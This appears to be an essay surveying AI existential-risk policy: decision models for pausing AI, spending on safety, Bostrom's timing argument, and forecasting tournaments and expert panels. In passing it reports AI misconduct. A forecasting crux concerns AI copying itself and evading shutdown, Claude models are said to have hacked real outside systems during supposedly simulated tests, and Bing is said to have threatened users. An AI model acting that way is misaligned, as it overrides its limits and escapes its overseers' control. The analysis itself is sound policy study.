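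The small model shows when such a plan is worth having. Suppose an official puts the risk at 10%, and a safety test has a likelihood ratio of 5 for a fail and 1/5 for a pass. A fail would raise the estimate to 36% and a pass would lower it to 2.2%. In the low-rivalry case, both results are above the 2% tipping point, so the official should delay without waiting for the test. In the high-rivalry case, the tipping point is 17%, and only a fail would raise the estimate above it. The best plan is then to proceed but to delay if the AI fails, and the test is useful because its result changes the decision.

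Leading AI companies have adopted commitments of this kind. Mengesha credits these commitments with clear triggers, named decision-makers and promises to withhold models that lack the required safeguards, but finds that each applies within a single company and treats each hazard separately. Anthropic has proposed that a company could lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without those safeguards. This is also an if-then rule, but it would relax precautions just as the danger grows. Mengesha and colleagues add that thresholds differ between companies and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

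Uncertainty about the threshold can undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players can avert a disaster only if they invest enough between them. When they don't know how much is enough, investment collapses because each player doubts that the others will do their part. To counter this, Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their if-then plans in advance. Some might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

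### Growth, longer lives and extinction

In the small model the lost benefits, b, were only 0.001. Some economists and philosophers think AI's benefits could be so large that they dominate the calculation. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much existential risk a society should accept in return for them. He imagines an AI that, each year it is used, raises consumption by 10% but carries a fixed chance of human extinction. Society should keep using it as long as the growth rate divided by the annual risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American that value is about 6.

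If the annual risk is 1%, the ratio is 10, and society should start. As people become richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, and society stops when that value reaches 10. In one version this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and humanity runs a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, and society should never start. Jones made up both risks for illustration and doubts that anyone can rule out either.

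The 40-year result also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with the parameter γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling and extra consumption soon adds little. In that case, with a 1% annual risk, society should stop after four and a half years, having run a total extinction risk of 4%.

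In a second version, the extinction risk comes once, when AI is adopted, instead of every year, and AI can also lengthen lives. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption isn't worth a 10% risk of extinction, but doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a risk of more than 25%, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. An official who puts P(doom) at 10% and accepts these assumptions should therefore care less about whether the figure is 8% or 12% than about whether AI will make people live much longer.

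Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, Jones finds that a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change death rates, since extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI halves death rates, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives.

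Jones leaves out the option of pausing while researchers make AI safer. Houlden (2024) added it in an extension of *The A.I. Dilemma*, and in August 2025 reported that an error in the original code had caused it to miss some cases in which a pause was best. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table allows.

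### How much to spend on safety

Governments can also pay to make AI safer without delaying it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically assign to a life when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person.

Jones's baseline is a one-time 1% risk of extinction at the end of a decade. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even without counting future generations. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a pandemic with a death rate of about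 0.3%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the runs it was at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money could do little to reduce it. Someone who doubles their estimate of the risk to 2% but decides that money can remove only a twentieth of it should lower their preferred spending from the baseline 15.8% of GDP to zero.

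The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how effective the spending would be, since nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces risk. The conclusion that some large sum is justified seems more secure. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise find that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. Safety spending also need not slow AI down, so people who oppose a pause because they fear a rival would get ahead can still support it.

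### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to bring existential risk from AI to wide attention, and some readers were surprised when *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argued for accepting a lot of that risk. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will otherwise die eventually.

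The simplest calculation counts only people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, that average would rise to about 1,400. If p is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so p must be below 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the 40, the cutoff drops to 33%.

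Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. About 2.5% of the people now alive die during each year of waiting. Bostrom's formula also implies a tipping point for this question, an initial risk above which some delay is worthwhile. The waits below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Tipping point | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
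|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Two people who both put the risk at 10% should disagree about delay if one expects safety research to remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year and the other expects it to remove half. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after the first system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study that system directly. He therefore tends to favour moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

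Several changes in the assumptions favour a longer wait. If people discount the future at 3% a year and safety research makes no progress, the best policy at a 50% risk changes from launching immediately to never launching. People would lose less by waiting if ageing could be treated without superintelligence. They would also lose less if a life of about seventy years were complete and further years added little, a view Bostrom considers and rejects.

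The largest omission is people not yet born, whom Bostrom leaves for later work, though he acknowledges that existential risk becomes a central concern once they are counted. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom says the analysis implies no particular policy on its own, partly because real pauses can go wrong. A pause might come too early to help or drive research underground, which would lower r in the small model. It might also intensify competition between countries, which would raise q, or become permanent, which would raise b.

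The small model can also include Bostrom's main point. If a year's delay deprives 2.5% of the people now alive of their chance at a vastly longer life, b is roughly 0.025 instead of 0.001, and the low-rivalry tipping point rises from 2% to about 10%. An official who puts the risk at 5% would then switch from delaying to proceeding because of a belief about medicine, even though their risk estimate had not changed.

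### Whether to wait for better evidence

With so many uncertain inputs, policymakers may want to wait for better evidence. In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" policies only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence. They wanted researchers to establish AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing technology. Governor Gavin Newsom similarly appealed to science when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill aimed partly at catastrophic harms.

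Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them depend on industry money. Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with those that tobacco and fossil fuel interests once used to delay regulation, and note that five of the seventeen authors of *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties justify checking the argument carefully but don't refute it.

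The reply's strongest point concerns disasters without precedent. Casper and colleagues note that *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it exploded. If the risk per launch was 1 in 100, as the engineers thought, the probability of nine successes was 91%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers thought, the probability was almost 100%. The likelihood ratio is about 0.91, so the flights gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure. A few years without an AI catastrophe are similarly weak evidence that the risk is low, particularly while the systems keep changing.

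The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting, testing and monitoring, and wanted policymakers to look into transparency requirements. Casper and colleagues mainly want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, and complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no definite role in producing it. Such rules impose little burden and are easy to repeal, so their tipping point is very low and weak evidence can justify them. A long pause has a much higher tipping point if rivalry is intense or the lost benefits are large, so demanding stronger evidence makes more sense there. But in the low-rivalry case, a government that won't impose a delay without proof of danger is acting as if p were below 2%, and it needs a reason to believe that.

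In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is "not meaningful", because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates, and that governments shouldn't act on such speculation. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. The small model supports their position for some measures. Better defences against cyberattacks and epidemics also reduce other dangers, which makes q negative. If q is −0.01, L is 0.25 and b is 0.001, the right-hand side of the inequality is negative, and the measure is worthwhile even if P(doom) is zero.

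Resilience measures don't settle every decision. They offer little protection against extinction, since nobody would be left to recover, and a government that adopts only these measures has still decided not to delay AI development. There are also no past cases from which to calibrate the probability that a pause would let a hostile state develop superintelligence first, so anyone who rejects P(doom) for lack of data should be equally reluctant to cite that risk as a reason to proceed.

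## Structured debates between concerned and sceptical forecasters

When people with very different estimates of AI risk argue for weeks, they learn each other's reasons but mostly keep their own estimates. The best evidence comes from two Forecasting Research Institute projects that brought experts together with superforecasters, generalists whose short-range forecasts have proved accurate.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

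The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts, spent four months in 2022 estimating the chances of various catastrophes. Rewarding only accuracy, as ordinary tournaments do, works badly for existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). The organisers therefore also rewarded written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning.

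The groups hardly converged on AI. The median AI expert saw a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe (the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years) by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much smaller.

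Some readers blamed the tournament's design. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and couldn't absorb them while answering a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning.

### Eight weeks on one disagreement

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these complaints with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly examine their dispute. The collaboration ran in April and May 2023. A version of the paper appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 as *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*.

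The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. The organisers found them first through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then through a wider search.

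Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks they also held a video call with someone from the other group, in which each summarised the other's view. The sceptics also read a set of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

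| | Starting median | Final median | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Accounts of the study give different pairs of medians because some use the starting values and others use the final ones. Lohn, for example, uses the starting values of 0.25 and 0.001.

Even the small convergence had little to do with the debate. The concerned group's median fell by five points because its middle participant went from 25% to 20%, in response to the recent release of GPT-4 and to influential people taking AI risk more seriously than the participant had expected. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the response of policymakers and the public. A fourth, who went from 65% to 55%, had come to think that AI might take over without immediately killing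 everyone.

Some participants did change their estimates in response to arguments. One sceptic rose from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly after concluding that AI might not care about humans at all. That multiplied the sceptic's odds by about 2.8, not much less than the 3.5-fold fall in the odds of a concerned participant who went from 60% to 30%. Excluding one corrected typing error, 15 of the 22 participants changed their estimates. Five sceptics raised theirs and four lowered theirs, so the changes among sceptics largely cancelled out.

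The way participants were selected also made convergence less likely. The sceptics had already been through four months of debate in the tournament and their forecasts had stayed below 1%, while the organisers chose concerned participants partly for their ability to present their side's case. Both groups probably included few people who were easy to persuade, so the result is a poor guide to how an undecided official would respond to the same arguments.

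### Putting a number on a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 forecasting questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each.

They ranked these questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn about the main question from the answer to the crux. A crux scores high if the person is unsure of the answer and would change their view of the main question a lot after learning it. An event that the person considers almost impossible scores low, even if it would change their view greatly.

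The calculation uses the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and confident mistakes cost a lot. If an answer moves someone from an old estimate to a new one, the expected gain in score, judged by the new estimate, is

new × log(new/old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new)/(1 − old))

and the value of information is the average of this gain over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities.

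A concerned participant with the alias Riley put the risk of existential catastrophe at 30%. One crux concerned five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Riley gave a 20% chance that at least three of them would say by 2030 that they had halved their P(doom), the probability they assign to an AI catastrophe.

| Answer | Riley's probability | Riley's new estimate | Gain in score (base-10 logs) |
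|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 15% | 0.0265 |
| No | 80% | 33.75% | 0.0014 |

The crux's value of information is 0.2 × 0.0265 + 0.8 × 0.0014, or about 0.0064. Riley's expected gain from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen is 0.265, so the crux provides about 2.4% of that gain. This made it one of the best questions in the study.

Riley supplied the 15%, and the organisers calculated the 33.75%. A consistent person's possible future estimates must average, weighted by probability, to their present one, and 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 33.75% is 30%. By the same rule, a sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever rising to 1%, whatever the crux.

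Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has so little uncertainty to remove that even the oracle would be worth only 0.0034 to them. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore compare cruxes mainly by their value as a percentage of the maximum possible for each person.

### The strongest cruxes

The table gives median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't average out as Riley's numbers do.

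| By 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their P(doom) | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
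| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |
| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. Of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers' views, seven would have ignored those views completely. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that forecasters were simply deferring to people like themselves. A person who trusts someone's reasoning can take a change of mind as a sign that good new evidence has appeared.

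Many popular talking points were useless as cruxes. Neither compulsory testing nor US economic growth averaging 4% a year made a difference to the forecasts of the median member of either group.

The first question in the table is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find all three abilities. This question did the most to bring the groups together, and was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

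Blake, a sceptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%, were the median pair on this question. If the evaluators find the abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening their disagreement. If not, Blake would stay near 0.2% and Yael would drop to 19.4%. Their pooled views give a 22% chance that the evaluators find the abilities, so the expected gap after learning the answer is about 21.7 points, down from 22.7. On the study's logarithmic scale, the answer would remove an expected 5.35% of their disagreement, or 1.2 points by the report's conversion.

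Most of that convergence depends on nothing alarming happening. A positive finding would multiply the median sceptic's estimate by ten (a likelihood ratio of about 10), but that sceptic sees only a 1% chance of such a finding. The concerned group thinks one is more likely and would change its estimates less in response. Some of its members would be reassured, because they would conclude that competent evaluators had caught the danger in time.

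A "no" cannot be final until the end of 2030, so most of the expected agreement can't arrive before then. Evidence on the mathematics question, which named the Collatz conjecture, the unsolved Hilbert problems and the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, has come sooner. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". Neither group had thought this likely by 2030, but by their own forecasts it should barely change their estimates of existential risk. The concerned group's median is slightly lower if the answer is yes than if it is no.

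Other questions may be hard to settle, such as whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power, for instance by hacking autonomously. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in which they had been told that everything was simulated. A concerned forecaster could count that as autonomous hacking, while a sceptic could call it a badly configured test. For the answer to be yes, the developer must also try to disable the model in response.

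People may also be poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants mostly said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet three lowered theirs during the project because of the political response to AI. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said that two AI disasters, the second larger than the first, would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. When these participants later had an hour to consider the same question, their median answer was 17%, below the group's starting median. With 11 people in each group, many of the lower rankings could also easily have come out differently by chance.

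### Why the groups still disagreed

One possible explanation is that the two groups hadn't understood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone to list the other group's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched that group's own account of its arguments. They call this moderate evidence against a failure of engagement in one place and strong evidence in another. "Moderate" seems right, because a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics' list omitted one of the concerned group's main arguments, that survival requires many things to go right. Three of the 11 concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people on each side still felt misunderstood.

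Different expectations about the next few years explain only a little of the disagreement between the two groups. The best single question closes about 5% of the gap. Even when each participant could pick the crux most informative to them, its median value was 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. Several surprises together might do more, but nobody asked participants how they would respond to a combination.

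Longer-range expectations matter much more. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of tasks that still needed people. They also saw a fair chance that society would choose not to deploy the most powerful systems or would find them too expensive.

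At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes that AI might cause over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
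| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The two groups' forecasts for the whole period, 40% and 30%, look close because the question counts milder disasters and extends well beyond 2100. Counting milder disasters shrinks the ratio between the groups' forecasts for 2100 from roughly 200 to 1 for existential catastrophe to less than 5 to 1 for any bad outcome. It doesn't shrink the gap in percentage points, which is still 27 before 2100. That gap narrows only over the longer period, because sceptics spread the risk they expect across later centuries. The longer forecasts are also guesses about the year 3023, and the evidence on forecasting skill comes mostly from questions that events settle within two years.

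The timing matters for policy because a sceptic who expects trouble in 2300 can reasonably leave more of the work to later generations, though not all the sceptics wanted to. One thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity were both "too damn high" and called for the same policy.

The remaining explanation is that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Sceptics tended to think catastrophe would require many steps to all go wrong, while concerned participants thought survival would require many steps to all go right. Suppose five independent steps each have a 50% chance of going well. The probability of catastrophe is about 3% if it requires all five to go badly, but about 97% if survival requires all five to go well. The participants therefore had to decide which outcome was the default, and learning more about any one step would not settle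 that.

Sceptics also put more trust in precedent and less in arguments with several theoretical steps. This fits the data well, particularly each group's indifference to the other's authorities, but the study didn't test it directly. Another reader of the online summary objected that the concerned group might use such arguments only about AI, in which case the two groups wouldn't differ in general worldview. Testing this would require having the same people debate an unrelated subject.

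Even people who share an estimate can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. The organisers asked how the risk of existential catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten participants said it would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same. The concerned group split six to five, and the majority thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI.

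### Who was right about the near future

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

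Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so their forecasts were closer to the outcome on AI but further from it on climate.

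Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so officials have a reason to consult a group of forecasters instead of the most impressive one.

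The AI results are some evidence for the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters', so someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now favour the experts' by nearly 4 to 1. The results on the other AI questions also favour the experts, but they add less evidence than they seem to because they all measure the same fast progress.

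These results don't settle who is right about existential risk. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-range risk estimates, for AI or for anything else. Faster progress is mainly evidence about when powerful AI will arrive, and the 2023 sceptics already expected it by 2100. Their doubts were about whether it would have dangerous goals, whether people could restrain it and whether it could kill everyone. The comparison also can't be used to show that the concerned group of 2023 was right, because the organisers recruited most of that group from outside the tournament.

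### How other disputes turn out

Deadlock is common in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar said that people just become a little more open-minded.

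No scholar said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had changed their views too little. Some of this is probably motivated reasoning, but selection may also contribute. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody from an abandoned project replied. Scholars whose theories did badly may also have been less willing to answer, or to enter a collaboration in the first place.

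The 34% isn't comparable with the 15 of 22 participants who changed their AI estimates, because the projects measured change differently. The scholars described in their own words whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, whereas the AI study counted even a move from 0.1% to 0.12%. Most of the scholars had also designed an experiment with their opponents and then had to explain its results. The AI forecasters had mainly each other's arguments, many of which they already knew, and they had no reason to change their estimates again for arguments they had already taken into account.

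People who disagree about a forecast can sometimes agree on policy. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI automating its own development within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to spread through the economy over decades. In November 2025, writers from both teams published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They still disagreed about how soon transformative AI would come, but they agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require more transparency from developers and build the capacity to track what they are doing. The statement doesn't give probabilities from before and after the discussions, so readers can't tell whether anyone changed their mind or whether the two teams had agreed on these policies all along.

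## Expert surveys and forecasts repeated over time

To find out whether people have changed their minds about AI, researchers have to ask the same people the same question at different times. Few surveys of AI experts do this.

### Asking the same people twice

Suppose 60 of 100 respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the other 40 put it at 20%. The median is 2%. If 20 of the less worried people don't answer the next survey, 40 remain in each group and the median rises to 11%, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

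The best-known series of AI researcher surveys ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 the organisers invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and the number of participants roughly quadrupled. Any difference between the 2022 and 2023 results may therefore reflect the change of sample as well as changes of mind.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that avoids most of these problems by surveying the same people every month. The panel, known as LEAP, comes from the institute that ran the 2022 persuasion tournament. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. It also surveyed 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. "Expert" is a broad label here,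 since fewer than a quarter of the experts were computer scientists.

### Nine months of small changes

In the first wave, in summer 2025, panellists predicted AI's impact on society by 2040 using the Technological Richter Scale, the forecaster Nate Silver's ranking of inventions. Credit cards are at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8 (the century), agriculture at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels, which gives an expected level for each panellist. They answered again in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the two sets of answers from people who completed both waves.

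| Mean expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast. The others moved by more than one level, with 15% raising their forecast and 11% lowering it.

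The published figures don't show whether the averages rose through many small increases, fewer large ones, or a mixture. If everyone who moved by more than a level moved by 1.5 levels, the rises and falls would nearly cancel, adding only 0.06 to the mean. Most of the increase would then have to come from the other 74%, who would have risen by about a fifth of a level on average. But if the large rises were 2.5 levels and the large falls 1.5, these moves alone would add 0.21 to the mean, and the other 74% needn't have moved at all.

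Small changes in individual forecasts can also produce a large change in the share of experts who gave Level 8 more probability than any other level. That share rose from 38% to 53%. An expert who gave 36% to Level 7 and 34% to Level 8 could join this group by moving three percentage points from Level 7 to Level 8, which would raise their expected level by only 0.03.

These changes are small compared with the panellists' own uncertainty. Across LEAP's early questions, Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in forecasts. The rest was uncertainty within each person's forecast, and people who are that unsure can learn a lot of news without changing their forecasts much.

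Drop-outs probably don't explain the rise. The second wave had 335 experts and superforecasters. If the first was about as large, the comparison leaves out roughly 70 people, who would have had to lower their forecasts by at least three-quarters of a level on average to cancel the increase among the others. But people who keep answering long monthly surveys may follow AI more closely than those who stop, so the true change could be somewhat smaller.

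The gap between superforecasters and experts shrank by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level. That is more convergence than months of debate produced in 2022 and 2023, although those debates were about catastrophe. This scale measures impact of any kind, so a technology rated as important as agriculture could be mostly good. The superforecasters, who raised their estimate of AI's importance the most, were also the most optimistic about it. Seventy percent of them expected in the same wave that AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

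### Forecasts that fell behind events

The panellists may have revised too little. In the second wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over the period, that is about a 6% chance in the first year. The Navier–Stokes solution came almost exactly a year after that wave. The blogger Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving such a problem that year.

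One surprise with a forecast probability of 5% or 6% proves little, but there were others. In spring 2026, panellists forecast the longest software tasks an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a test put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

The writer and LEAP panellist Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more of the panel's forecasts with events. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and most panellists expected less. By September the best score was 94%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion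 in July. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and has long argued that AI is advancing fast, but the list includes Todd's own mistakes, and nearly all the errors about capabilities were underestimates.

Individual forecasters who publish their reasoning can show why they changed their estimates, which can't be learned from a panel's median alone. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts every quarter. It reports that within about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons include a new version of the task-length measurements and results from newer models. Outsiders can check those reasons and decide whether to revise their own forecasts.

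### Risks and benefits under slow and rapid progress

LEAP's experts think the danger from AI depends on how fast it advances, so being wrong about the pace should matter to them. In May and June 2026 they forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave separate answers for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. In the next wave, in June and July, they answered similar questions about benefits. The figures below come from two Forecasting Research Institute reports, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The second covers what appears to be the latest published wave.

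| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US cybercrime losses reported for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

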